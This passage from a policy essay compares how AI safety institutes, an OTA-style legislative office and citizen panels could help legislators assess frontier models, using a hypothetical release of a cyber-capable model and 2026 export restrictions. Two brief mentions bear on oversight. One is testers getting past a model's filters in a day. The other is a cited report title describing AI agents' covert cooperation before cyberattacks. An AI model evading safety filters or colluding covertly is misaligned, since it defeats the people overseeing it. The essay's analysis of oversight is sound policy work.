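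Some writers respond by narrowing what oversight covers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI has so many uses that a single system for governing all of it is unlikely to be possible now, and that governing the most advanced models is more realistic. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas favors governing capabilities. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of his book on global AI governance, he doubts that banning techniques would work, partly because the same technique can serve good and bad purposes.

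The AI institutes have similarly narrowed their work by concentrating on severe risks. This makes the job manageable but neglects many of the concerns constituents bring to their representatives. For example, testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons does not help a school district find out whether homework still teaches anything, and older, weaker models can already write the homework.

OTA's method for broad subjects, which was to study a field as a whole and then follow up with narrower work, would suit AI better. Blair describes how a study of competition in the electricity industry led to others on whether the electromagnetic fields from additional power lines would affect the environment. An office could keep one general account of what AI models can do and write short studies for each committee on its own field. The banking and farming committees would then start from the same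 facts, but they would compete for the office's few analysts, and its board would have to decide which committee's study to do first.

### Pay and computing power

All these designs need people who understand the newest models, and governments cannot match what companies pay such people. The standard pay scale for American civil servants stops at roughly $200,000 a year. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service. Anthropic has advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares, and in 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

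The gap in computing power is even wider. Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 advanced chips, which researchers in many fields share. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips. That is up to about 180 times as many, though the comparison is rough because the chips are of different types.

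These figures overstate the problem, because an institute does not train the models it tests. Testing takes far less computing power, though it will need more as models learn to work for longer on their own. A legislative office would need much less, since its staff mainly have to understand other people's results and notice what is missing.

Such an office also has to replace its expertise quickly. OTA could do this because its staff served on much the same terms as congressional aides, so managers could hire different people when the subjects changed. Blair contrasts this with the other agencies that support Congress, whose staff have something closer to civil service protection. The drawback for OTA employees was that they might lose their jobs when priorities changed.

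Depending on a few experts is risky even when they are good. Genus and Stirling recall Collingridge's warning about Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe worked for a maker of leaded fuel additives, and too few independent scientists were studying lead to correct him. Officials could repeat the mistake with AI if everyone who can judge a model's safety works for its developer or relies on the same few tests.

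### Should a legislature delay a new model?

Suppose a company tells a legislative committee that in six weeks it will release a new model that is unusually good at finding software security flaws. Criminals could use it to break into hospital systems, but hospital IT staff could also use it to find and fix the flaws first. Some members want to delay the release.

To decide, they need to know how much the model would help an attacker who already has other tools, and whether defenders would use the extra weeks well. They also need to know whether anyone has the legal power to order a delay. Then they have to judge how much inconvenience the public should accept for a smaller risk.

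The AI institute could best answer the question about attackers. If the company gave it access at once, it could finish its automated tests and closer checks in two to four weeks. The committee could then learn before the release, for example, that the model completed eight of ten practice break-ins, up from five for its predecessor, and that testers got past its filters in a day. The institute could not promise that the model was safe. It would normally report to the developer and ministers, so the committee would need an agreement in advance to see the results.

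**The OTA-style office** would be more useful for assessing the effects of a delay. Within two weeks, its staff could write a memo explaining which laws apply, how fast hospitals have repaired similar flaws, and how soon a rival might release an equally capable model. They could also set out options, such as releasing the model on schedule, giving defenders a month's head start, or waiting until the filters pass a stated test. Only a few staff would write the memo, without an advisory panel, so the company's allies could dismiss it more easily than a full report.

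A review as thorough as the one on lie detectors, or a full study, would come too late for this model but could help the committee write a rule for later models. The office would report to the committee and could also publish its work.

**The citizen panel** would miss the deadline unless it already existed, since organizers need at least two months to recruit and prepare members. Its members could not measure a model's hacking skill, but before a case arose they could advise on questions such as how long millions of users should wait for a model to reduce the danger to hospitals, or whether large banks should get it before small clinics do. Legislators who received that advice in the spring could use it in the autumn for any company's model, and the public could see whether they had followed it.

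Events in 2026 show how little time a legislature may have. In mid-June, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fearing they would help with cyberattacks. Two weeks later it let some trusted American companies use Mythos, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on July 1 that the Commerce Department was lifting its controls. The freeze lasted about three weeks. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess the model before its public launch.

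The administration made these decisions, and Congress would have struggled to take part. If a committee had asked a congressional office a question on the first day, an answer two weeks later would have arrived just as the government began to relax the restrictions. Testers could have finished automated tests by then, but the organizers of a new citizen panel would still have been inviting participants.

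The restrictions gave the assessors time, and a legislature could make them a regular procedure. Letting defenders use a model a few weeks before everyone else is easy to reverse, so it follows Collingridge's advice better than a ban or an immediate release. But legislators can oversee such a procedure only if they know the standard that officials apply. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models but did not release it to the public. A committee that relied on public documents could not have known how strict the tests were.
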